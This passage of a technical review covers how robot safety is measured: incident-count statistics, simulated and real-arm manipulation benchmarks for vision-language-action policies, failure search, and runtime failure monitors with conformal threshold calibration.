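Incident counts are hard to interpret even when every report is accurate. If robots cause harm at a rate of $\lambda$ incidents per hour of use, operate for $E$ hours, and a share $r$ of incidents becomes public, the expected number of public incidents is

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \lambda\,E\,r$$

The danger is the injury rate, $\lambda$, but the public usually learns only $K$, the number of injuries made public. Suppose two fleets each run for a million hours. The first causes 10 injuries and reports all of them. The second causes 100, but only 5 become public. The second fleet is ten times as dangerous, yet it appears to have caused half as many injuries.

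Researchers can at least compare driverless car crashes in the United States with the amount of driving, because a standing NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes and California publishes ride counts. No common rule requires incidents involving humanoid robots to be reported, and nobody publishes the total hours these robots spend near people. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to grow about 3.5-fold from 2025 to 2026. If hours of use grew at the same rate, public incidents would rise by the same factor, even if the robots had become no more dangerous.

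Comparing hazards also requires knowing how often cars encounter each one. Suppose a fleet of cars encounters 1,000 chains and 10 million pedestrians in a year, and hits ten of each. Both hazards would appear equally often in the crash records, but the risk per encounter would be 1 in 100 for chains and 1 in a million for pedestrians. NHTSA's 127 crashes therefore show what automated cars hit, but we can't use them to work out which obstacles the cars handle worst.

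Mandatory reports can be incomplete too. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Yet the one-day and ten-day reports that Cruise had to send to NHTSA both omitted it, according to Koopman. A database built from those reports would have recorded a collision with a pedestrian but not the dragging, which the car's software caused after the car had stopped.

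Published explanations of the causes are even rarer, and they often come from the company involved. Quinn Emanuel was asked about Cruise's dealings with regulators, and its report does not assess the safety of the cars. Exponent examined the technical causes, but the public version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The NTSB is independent, but it also relied on Uber for the driving data and for the test of the revised software.

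Past incidents may also give little warning of a different kind of accident. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passing pedestrian damaged it. The other two were collisions with a bent post and a parked car. None involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian, even though the cars' software had no provision for people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

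## What simulated and laboratory tests can say about danger

Accident records seldom show how many attempts robots made for each injury. In a test, developers choose the number of attempts and can record everything that happens, including harm that nobody would report, such as a cup knocked over during a successful delivery. But most robot benchmarks, including LIBERO, record only whether the robot completed the task. Kim and colleagues find that safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects are scarce. They divide safety evidence into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical observations. A benchmark can at best provide statistical support, and only for conditions like those it tests.

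### Checking a safety rule at every step

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 simulated household tasks in six families, all built around explicit safety rules. In Clutter, a robot arm takes an object out of crowded tableware without toppling or dropping anything. In Cabinet, it puts an object into a drawer, and in Stack, it removes objects from a pile. In both Lid and Jar, it must close a container before lifting it. In Dusty, it wipes a container and pours food in without touching the food.

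The rules use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For the Jar tasks, the rule is

$$\big(\text{on}(\textit{jar}, \textit{table}) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{closed}(\textit{jar})\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\text{intact}(\textit{jar})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{W}$ ("weak until") means the jar must stay on the table unless and until it is closed. The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". A jar is intact if it hasn't fallen to the floor or tilted by more than 30 degrees.

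Before a rollout starts, software turns each part of the rule into a small state machine. The machine for the first part starts in a waiting state. It switches permanently to "satisfied" if the jar closes, or to "violated" if the jar leaves the table while open. At every simulated step, the program reads positions, angles and contacts directly from the simulator and updates the machine. The program never stops the robot, so a policy can break the rule and still complete the task.

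The program uses no language model or other learned judge, so anyone with the recorded states can reproduce its verdict. But the verdict still depends on how good the rules are. The program counts a spill only when a container has lost more than 15% of its liquid, and none of the six families has a rule about people, speed or force. The tests therefore measure damage to household objects much more directly than danger to a person.

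### Unsafe successes and idle robots

Peng and colleagues tested four VLAs: π0, π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and the smaller SmolVLA. They fine-tuned a separate version of each for every task family, using 40 demonstrations per task. All 8,000 demonstrations completed the task without breaking its rule. The researchers also tested three of the models as downloaded, without fine-tuning.

Each task had its original scene and four altered ones, making 1,000 scenarios in all, and each model attempted every scenario three times. Some further experiments brought the total to over 23,000 rollouts. The table covers the fine-tuned models in the original scenes, with 600 rollouts per model. Its third and fourth columns are calculated from the published counts.

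| Model | Successes | Successes that broke a rule | The same, without Clutter | Violations once the robot touched an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 191 | 12 (6%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 21% |
| π0 | 192 | 30 (16%) | 30 of 58 (52%) | 25% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 118 | 25 (21%) | 25 of 33 (76%) | 32% |
| SmolVLA | 57 | 12 (21%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 42% |

Peng and colleagues report that between 6% and 21% of successful rollouts broke a rule, depending on the model. That range understates the problem outside the Clutter family, which produced most of the successes and in which no model broke a rule in simulation. In the other five families combined, the share was between 20% and 92%, though SmolVLA's figure is based on only 13 successes.

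π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate, yet π0 broke a rule in 24% of all its rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%. A developer who compared only their successes would have had no reason to prefer either.

The models without fine-tuning almost never completed a task, but they broke no rule in 78% to 83% of rollouts. Much of this apparent safety came from doing nothing. They touched a relevant object in only 33% to 56% of rollouts, and when they did, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. The overall violation rate is a product:

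$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{contact}) \cdot P(\text{violation} \mid \text{contact})$$

For π0 without fine-tuning, this is 56.3% × 29.6%, or 16.7%. After fine-tuning, it is 95.8% × 24.8%, or 23.8%. The fine-tuned robot handled objects more safely, but it handled them so much more often that it broke more rules in total. The second factor is the better measure of how carefully a policy behaves, but the product matters more to people whose belongings the robot handles.

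Models without fine-tuning typically broke the rules almost as soon as they touched something. Fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 often broke them later, in Stack typically about a quarter of the way through the time left after first contact.

### More demonstrations and clearer instructions

To test whether more data would help, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. In Clutter, its success rate rose from 64% to 80%. In Cabinet, eight demonstrations cut the violation rate after contact from 73% to 35%, but adding more had no clear effect: the rate was 32% with 20 demonstrations, 42% with 32 and 30% with 40. The robot never completed more than 4 of 105 Cabinet attempts safely.

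This is fairly weak evidence that more demonstrations don't make robots safer. It comes from one model, and Clutter had no violations to reduce, so only the Cabinet result is relevant. Peng and colleagues suggest that the robot needs different demonstrations, such as recoveries from near-failures, which would fit the theory of compounding error.

Adding the safety rule in plain English to the robot's instructions, during both training and testing, raised the share of contacts without a violation in the Jar tasks by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three models tested. In Stack, it lowered that share for two models and raised it slightly for the third. π0.5 safely completed 19 of 78 Jar tasks with the rule, compared with 21 without it, so its improvement came from tasks it failed without a violation.

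### What changes in the scene did

The four altered scenes kept the same safety rule but had a recoloured target, a reworded instruction, objects in new positions or a different room. π0.5 completed 29.8% of tasks safely in the original scenes and 21.8% in a different room. Rewording the instruction cut SmolVLA's safe successes from 45 to 3 out of 600.

These declines mostly reflect lost competence. Averaged over the four changes, each fine-tuned model's violation rate after contact moved by less than four percentage points, and SmolVLA's fell. Some combinations were much worse; when the objects in Cabinet moved, π0's violation rate after contact rose from 31% to 54%.

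π0.5's results in Jar show why it is important to count contacts. With the jar in its original place, the robot touched a relevant object in 77 of 78 rollouts and broke a rule in 30. When the researchers moved the jar, it touched something in only 40 rollouts and broke a rule in 27. The overall violation rate fell slightly, while the rate after contact rose from 39% to 67%.

### The same tasks on a real arm

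Peng and colleagues repeated part of the test on a physical arm. They used three fine-tuned models and two scenes, one from Clutter and one from a shortened version of Cabinet in which the robot only had to open the drawer and keep its path clear. Each model ran in the original version of each scene and in a changed version, where either the target looked different or the objects had moved. Each of the twelve combinations had 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts.

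Across the twelve, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success. For violations it was 0.09, which is close to no relationship at all. The published counts, added up over the three models, show where the two disagreed:

| Task | Scene | Simulated rollouts with a violation | Real rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Original | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
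| Clutter | Changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet | Original | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet | Changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In the changed Clutter scene, π0.5 completed the task in 27 of 30 real rollouts and 18 of 30 simulated ones, so the simulation underestimated its success rate. However, 14 of the 27 real successes broke a safety rule, while none of the 18 simulated successes did.

The close agreement in the original Cabinet scene is also misleading, because it disappears for individual models. π0.5, π0 and GR00T broke a rule in 6, 9 and 12 simulated rollouts, and in 4, 4 and 21 real ones. In the changed scene the simulated counts were 4, 6 and 9, while the real ones were 19, 14 and 4. A developer who picked the model with the fewest simulated violations would have picked the one with the most real violations. (GR00T completed the task only three times in that scene, so its low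 count may partly reflect inaction.)

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation does not predict how unsafe a policy is, but their claim that it predicts which policy is safer is too strong. Simulation ranked the models correctly by safe success, but that measure depends heavily on whether a model can do the task. When simulation ranked one model above another by violations, they found that the ranking held in only two of six cases.

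How far should one trust a correlation of 0.09? With only twelve points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Thirty rollouts also measure a rate imprecisely. If the true violation rate is $p$ and there are $n$ rollouts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 5.5 percentage points for $p$ = 10% and $n$ = 30. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20%, a tester would need about 200 rollouts of each policy. Chance variation in the simulated Cabinet rates, which ranged from 13% to 40%, would tend to weaken any correlation.

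Chance can't explain the difference between the real and simulated results in Clutter, where the real robot broke a rule in 57 of 180 rollouts and the simulated robot in none of 180. The simulated robot also broke no rules in the main experiment, in about 4,000 Clutter rollouts where it touched a relevant object.

The cause is less clear, because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the operator scored the real rollouts while a program scored the simulated ones. A person might count a wobbling cup as toppled, while the program ignores any tilt below 45 degrees. The simulator's physics may also contribute. Peng and colleagues mention that some simulated tasks may include grasping assistance, which would make drops rarer in simulation if Clutter used it. Tracking the tilt of real objects and applying the program's thresholds would help separate these explanations.

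Simulated violation counts predicted real ones poorly in these two scenes. Two scenes are too few to show that this holds in general, but they do show that a simulation can predict success well and still predict harm poorly.

### Tests designed to predict success

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for predicting which policies trained on real recordings will do best on a real robot. The researchers adjusted the simulated arm until it reproduced recorded movements, placed photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

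Besides the ordinary correlation that Kadian and colleagues used for navigation, they measured how badly a simulator misranks policies. For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$, the mean maximum rank violation is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\, w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time. Swapping the best two gives an MMRV of 0.03, while swapping the worst two gives 0.37. The measure thus penalises mistakes that would matter to someone choosing a policy.

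For six policy versions on a Google robot, SIMPLER's average correlation with real success was 0.92 and its MMRV was 0.06. Error on held-out demonstrations was a much worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38, which supports the argument that recorded data can't show how a policy will perform when it controls a robot. However, three of the six versions were the same model at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning, and it is easier to rank a barely trained policy below a finished one than to rank two good ones.

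SIMPLER also revealed a weakness before anyone had seen it on hardware. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had the wrong surface colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Li and colleagues then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy. A simulator can therefore help identify what disturbs a policy, even if its success rates are inaccurate.

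Simulation is less suitable for measuring harm than for ranking policies. Li and colleagues aimed to rank policies correctly rather than reproduce reality exactly, and they gave objects typical densities and friction values for their materials. An error in friction may affect all the policies similarly and leave their ranking unchanged, but it could greatly change how often a mug slips.

Real-world tests avoid simulated physics altogether. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let people at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes for a common type of robot arm. Each evaluator ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference. In the simplest method for combining such preferences, each policy $A$ has a score $\theta_A$, and the probability that people prefer it to policy $B$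 is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means winning 73% of comparisons. Atreya and colleagues extended this formula to allow for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are good at different tasks.

RoboArena collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 rollouts in total. The ranking from paired comparisons was closer to the ranking from all the rollouts than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking came from the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons.

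A ranking doesn't measure how dangerous the best policy is. Evaluators often gave two policies the same score for progress but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently, and a swifter robot may be more dangerous near a person. A trained evaluator also tried every new policy first, ready to intervene, and only policies that passed went to the other universities. This sensible precaution means the results exclude some of the behaviour a safety test would look for.

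A newer approach replaces the physics simulator with a learned video model. The model receives the current camera images and the policy's proposed action, and generates the images that should follow. The policy then responds to those images, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to build simulated objects or choose their friction, which makes it much easier to test a policy in many rooms.

As with SIMPLER, a learned simulator's value for predicting success depends on paired results from real robots. There is more reason to doubt its predictions of harm, because the model learns what usually happens in its training videos, and robot datasets often leave out failed attempts, as Liu and colleagues' conveyor-belt data did. If the training videos rarely show a mug slipping, the model may show the mug rising safely with the gripper whatever the grip force. Images also don't directly show forces, so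 a crushing grip may look much like a gentle one.

### Other ways to measure safety

Several other benchmarks measure safety more directly, and Peng and colleagues compare them with ManiGuard. SafeManip applies temporal-logic rules to existing simulated kitchen tasks. Because those tasks weren't designed around the rules, some rules may seldom apply. OopsieVerse measures simulated damage from contact, liquids and heat, so it can distinguish a light knock from a hard one, which a simple rule about touching can't. However, its results depend on how realistically the simulator models damage.

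ASIMOV uses text and images to test whether a model recognises hazards and makes safe plans, but it doesn't test the resulting movements. For example, a robot might correctly refuse to put bleach in a drinking glass but still knock the glass off the table.

### How many clean trials are enough

On the real arm, π0.5 broke no rule in 30 rollouts of the original Clutter scene. If the rollouts are independent, the same calculation as for π0.7's six rooms rules out a true violation rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. In general, $n$ clean trials give an upper limit of

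$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 or more, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a violation. At one minute each, these would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing. If one violation occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000 trials. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the policy.

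At a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, a robot that handles 100 objects a day would average one violation about every three months. Few people would mind if it dropped a spoon that often, but they would mind if it burned someone.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. π0.5 broke no rules in 30 rollouts in the original scene, but it broke a rule in 17 of 30 when the target looked different or the objects had moved. The upper limit of 9.5% applied only to the original scene.

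### Searching for failures

In random testing, nearly all trials use conditions that the robot handles easily. A search program looks for conditions that bring the robot close to failure. It uses a safety margin $m(x)$, which is positive if the robot stays safe under conditions $x$ and negative if it breaks a rule. For a gripped mug, the margin could be the available friction force minus the weight. The program tests a range of conditions, then keeps testing new ones near those with the smallest margins until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

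The margin makes the search efficient because the program can look next near the tests that came close to a violation. A rule that records only "safe" or "violated" doesn't show which tests came close, though a tester could measure the jar's angle of tilt instead.

A search for failures might need only 200 trials to find one that random testing would miss in 20,000. But it doesn't show how common that failure is, and a search that finds nothing may have tested the wrong conditions.

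Importance sampling can estimate the rate. The tester deliberately draws difficult conditions from a distribution $q(x)$ instead of the natural distribution $p(x)$, then corrects for having done so:

$$\hat P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure under conditions that the tester has made 1,000 times more common counts as only a thousandth of a failure.

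Suppose a robot grips every 0.4 kg mug with 5.6 N per finger and therefore drops any mug with a friction coefficient below 0.35. If friction follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.067, about one mug in 10,000 falls. Estimating this rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about a million random trials. If the tester instead draws friction values centred on 0.35, half the mugs fall, and about 420 trials give the same precision.

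That saving depends on choosing $q$ well. If the robot also drops mugs when it lifts them too fast, but $q$ rarely includes fast lifts, the estimate may miss those drops and still appear precise. A good $q$ is hard to find when dozens of quantities are uncertain.

Both methods usually run in a simulator because they require many trials under carefully chosen conditions, some of them dangerous. Errors in the simulator therefore affect their results. If the average friction of real mugs is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the robot drops about 15 times as many as estimated from the 420 trials. If the simulator treats paper cups as rigid, neither method will find a crushed one. In ManiGuard's Clutter tasks, a better choice of conditions might have uncovered some violations, but not any that the simulated physics or the scoring rule made impossible.

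A search for failures in simulation can also find ones that wouldn't happen on a real robot, just as training in simulation can produce behaviour that works only there. Testers can identify these false failures by repeating the worst cases on a real robot, using a plastic mug or a padded dummy where a breakable object or a person would be at risk. This takes a few dozen real trials instead of thousands, but it can't reveal failures that the simulator never produces.

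Testers can create some difficult conditions with real hardware. They could wet half the mugs, measure how often the robot drops wet and dry ones, and weight the two rates by how common wet and dry mugs are in real kitchens. This avoids simulated physics, but testers have to think of testing wet mugs and know how common they are.

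## Detecting failure while the robot is running

Tests estimate how often a robot will fail, but they don't predict which attempts will fail. A runtime monitor tracks each rollout as it happens and raises an alarm when failure seems likely, so that the robot can stop or a person can step in. At each time $t$, the monitor computes a score $s_t$ and raises the alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The developer has to choose both the score and the threshold.

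### Distance from the training data

A monitor can look for unfamiliar situations by comparing the policy's internal features with those from its training data. The features are the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer turns them into actions. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

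where $f$ is the current feature vector and $\mu$ the average over the training data. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If both are 2 above average, $d^2$ is about 4. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, $d^2$ is 80, although neither value is unusual on its own.

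A VLA that plans a chunk of actions has a feature vector for each action. Seligmann and colleagues compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ separately for each position in the chunk and use the largest distance as the score. Their policies generate actions from random noise, which changes the features even if the camera images stay the same, so the monitor uses the same noise every time. Collecting the statistics took about an hour for one task. Collecting them also requires the fine-tuning data, which a user of someone else's model may not have.

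### Plans that disagree

When a robot replans before finishing an action chunk, successive plans overlap. If π0.7 executes 25 of its 50 planned actions, for example, the old and the new plan both cover the next 25 moments. If the two plans differ greatly, the policy may be in trouble. For one coordinate of the gripper's position, Seligmann and colleagues measure the disagreement as

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{v_t\,(H-R)}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{\,t-1}_{R+i}-a^{\,t}_{i}\right|$$

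where $H$ is the number of planned actions, $R$ the number executed, $a^{t-1}$ the old plan and $a^t$ the new one. The range of movement in the new plan, $v_t$, makes the score stricter for fine work. A 4 cm disagreement scores 0.1 if the arm is about to move 40 cm, but 0.8 if it is about to move 5 cm. The monitor averages this over the three coordinates.

A single large disagreement can be harmless, for instance when the policy switches between two good routes around a cup. Seligmann and colleagues therefore smooth the score, $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t$, and report that good detection requires strong smoothing. However, smoothing delays the alarm. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a constant high level, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to reach half that level, or 3.5 seconds at two plans a second.

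In tests of VLA-FAIL, the disagreement score worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. The feature distance score tended to work better when the robot kept retrying a failed action or fell back on a standard movement that didn't suit the scene. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is too high, and it adds only 1% to 2% to the computing time.

### Sensitivity to small perturbations

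A monitor can also run the policy several times with slightly different inputs and measure how much the actions vary. It might change the brightness of the image a little, or the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. If $a^1, \dots, a^K$ are the resulting actions and $\bar a$ is their average, the uncertainty score is

$$u_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|a^k-\bar a\right\|^2$$

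*SAFE* (2025) tests a version that varies only the noise. Generating ten sets of actions instead of one took 1.5 times as long for π0 and 2.2 times as long for π0-FAST, a variant that outputs actions as a sequence of symbols. Seligmann and colleagues tested a related method that adds noise to the planned actions and measures how well the policy can remove it. With 32 samples, it was too slow to run on the robot, so they applied it to recordings.

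An action can be wrong even when its uncertainty score is low. Zhou and colleagues' robot moved in nearly the same way even when given a meaningless string of letters, so it would hardly have reacted to small changes in the instruction. Its score would therefore have been close to zero while it did the wrong task.

### A classifier trained on past failures

The main method in *SAFE* learns from rollouts that people have labelled as successes or failures. A small network $g$ reads the policy's internal features $e_\tau$ at each planning step $\tau$, and a function $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. In one of two versions, the score is the running total

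$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Training pushes this total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The network adds less than a millisecond per step.

This method can ignore harmless novelty, because its training data can include unusual rollouts that succeeded, but it also needs examples of failure. For the hardware test, the researchers collected 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts for each of 13 tasks. Developers can collect that many failures when the robot drops blocks, but not when it burns someone. They would have to stage dangerous failures with harmless objects, and the monitor might not recognise the real failures.

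### How well the scores separate failures from successes

AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows *SAFE*'s results for the running-total version, on tasks the classifier had trained on and on new ones.

| Policy | Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
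|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, simulated | 73% | 73% |
| π0 | LIBERO, simulated | 74% | 73% |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO, simulated | 90% | 80% |
| π0 (reproduction) | SIMPLER, simulated | 90% | 85% |
| π0-FAST | Real Franka arm | 87% | 64% |

In simulation, the classifier averaged 78% on new tasks, compared with 71% for a score based on the variation among ten sets of actions. On the real arm, the classifier lost most of its advantage over guessing when the task was new. A simpler score based on distances to past successes and failures reached 60% there, but results varied by several points depending on which tasks were held out, so it is hard to tell which of the two methods is better. The researchers suggest that failures on the real arm were more varied.

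Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real-world tasks, including stacking and a long kitchen task, using π0.5 and a smaller model called X-VLA, with about 80 rollouts per policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures that the monitor detects. A perfect monitor scores 1. VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 on X-VLA and 0.77 on π0.5, and its scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across tasks and models. In simulation on LIBERO-Plus, the averages were 0.94 and 0.72. These figures aren't comparable with AUROC, because a monitor that guesses at random scores higher when the robot fails more often.

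Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination of their two scores, plan disagreement and feature distance, is reliable across tasks. Their hardware results only partly support this. Plan disagreement alone was at least as accurate as the combination in eight of the twelve task-model pairings, although the combination usually did better on a measure that also rewards early alarms. With π0.5 in the kitchen task, adding feature distance lowered the area under the curve from 0.99 to 0.74.

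Plan disagreement did much worse in the hardware test in *SAFE*, where a simpler version had an AUROC of only 38% on new tasks, so failed rollouts usually scored lower than successful ones. The difference may come from the normalisation and smoothing, or from the policies. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that policies fail in characteristic ways. In their simulations, π0 often repeated an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST swung its arm about and OpenVLA stopped moving. A classifier they trained only on the disagreement and size of movement in the planned actions had an AUROC of 74% on new tasks for π0-FAST but 30% for π0, probably because repeated grasps look too much like normal work.

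FailureSpot adds human labels to those signals. Ma and colleagues point out that SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, even the beginning, before anything has gone wrong, so they had people mark the moment when the robot first clearly departed from its task. To save labour, people label only the rollouts that a partly trained classifier is least certain about.

They tested it on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, three for training and seven new, with 500 rollouts per policy and no hardware. On the new tasks, it distinguished failed rollouts from successful ones with an AUROC of 82% for π0 and 83% for π0-FAST. Their retrained version of SAFE reached 68% and 70%. For OpenVLA, FailureSpot scored 50%, no better than guessing. (These are the results for the simpler of two network designs.)

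### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold using successful rollouts. Suppose a developer has recorded $n$ = 99 of them and accepts a false alarm in 5% of successful rollouts, so $\alpha$ = 0.05. For each rollout, the program finds the peak score $M_i = \max_t s_t^{(i)}$. It then sorts the peaks from smallest to largest and uses number

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95\rceil = 95$$

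as the threshold. The alarm sounds if a score exceeds the 95th smallest peak.

This works because the peak of one more successful rollout under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds whatever the score's distribution.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 rollouts, the true rate has about a 90% chance of being between 2% and 9%. Lower targets need more data, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 successful rollouts.

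The method puts no limit on missed failures, because failed rollouts don't enter the calculation. A monitor that gave every rollout a random score would also meet the 5% target, but it would detect only 5% of failures. A developer has to measure the detection rate on failed rollouts.

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of rollouts, and the monitor detects 80% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. In 1,000 rollouts, it will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. An operator who finds that three alarms in four are false may start to ignore them.

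Practical monitors adapt this method. *SAFE* uses a running total that can only rise, so it sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful rollouts at that point plus a margin. *VLA-FAIL* uses constant thresholds because its tasks vary a lot in length. If a monitor raises an alarm when either of two scores is too high, and each score has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%.

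### When conditions change

The ranking argument requires the new rollout to be like the calibration rollouts, and a rollout in a new kitchen may not be. If the lighting there raises the scores so that 40% of successful rollouts exceed the threshold, the false alarm rate is 40%. The lighting could also lower the scores of failing rollouts, so the monitor would miss more of them.

*SAFE* calibrated a failure monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. In three of five benchmarks, the monitor's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit.

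Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *SAFECAST* by rerunning the policy with irrelevant objects added to the scene, a reworded instruction, or both. They use the resulting rollouts, along with ordinary ones, both to train SAFE's classifier and to calibrate its threshold.

They tested it on 2,406 simulated LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy, and on a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and unusual starting poses. Their main measure is

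$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of failures detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of failures missed. The table gives averages over nine settings of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Policy and test | Alarm in every rollout | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
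| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four tests, but for π0 on the real arm it scored well below a monitor that always sounds the alarm. Such a monitor is useless in practice and scores well only because most of those rollouts failed, but scoring that far below it means that SAFECAST missed many failures. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, the strictest of the nine settings on false alarms, SAFECAST's $F_1$ was 0.30 and SAFE's was 0.17. With few false alarms, an $F_1$ of 0.30 corresponds to detecting roughly a fifth of failures.

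Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC areas, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These areas cover only the part of the curve that their settings of $\alpha$ reached, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean worse than guessing. For the same reason, the areas can't be compared with the AUROC figures for SAFE.

Using changed rollouts only for training gave an even higher $F_1$ of 0.58 for π0 on the real arm, so the benefit there came mostly from a better classifier. Simulated rollouts also helped, as a classifier trained on them and calibrated on changed real ones scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real rollouts. Adding different lighting, table textures and sentence structures generally gave worse results than extra objects and simple rewordings alone.

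The repair is empirical, and Rajaprakash and colleagues accept that it does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. If the calibration set mixes ordinary and changed rollouts, the guarantee covers new rollouts from the same mixture, and only on average. For example, if one scene in ten is changed, false alarm rates of 1% in ordinary scenes and 41% in changed ones average 5%. The real calibration data was also scarce, with 14 ordinary and 9 changed successful rollouts for π0.

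### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe outcomes

A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity can raise false alarms. A new tablecloth, for example, can make the camera images unlike anything in the training data without stopping the robot from clearing the table. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar states need not lead to failure, and *SAFE* objects to treating every new task as a failure for the same reason.

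Harm can also occur when nothing looks unusual. A wet mug may look like a dry one, so the features stay close to the training data until the mug slips. The features can also stay normal when the scene has changed. If a policy always reaches for the usual place, its last layer doesn't need to encode which bottle is there, so swapping water for bleach might barely change the features or the plans. VLA-FAIL's developers warn that it can miss failures of this kind, in which the robot confidently ignores an instruction.

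Failing at a task is also different from causing harm. SAFE, SAFECAST and VLA-FAIL define failure as not completing the task, and FailureSpot defines it as no longer making progress towards completion. In one of Peng and colleagues' real scenes, π0.5 broke a safety rule in 14 of its 27 successes. SAFE's training would label all 27 as successes and lower their failure scores. Conformal calibration on successful rollouts would then set the threshold high enough for most of them to pass without an alarm. To detect harm, a developer would have to label rollouts by whether they broke a safety constraint, and calibrate on those that didn't.

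### Whether the alarm comes before the harm

The four studies report when alarms occur relative to other events, but none measured the time between the alarm and a harmful contact.

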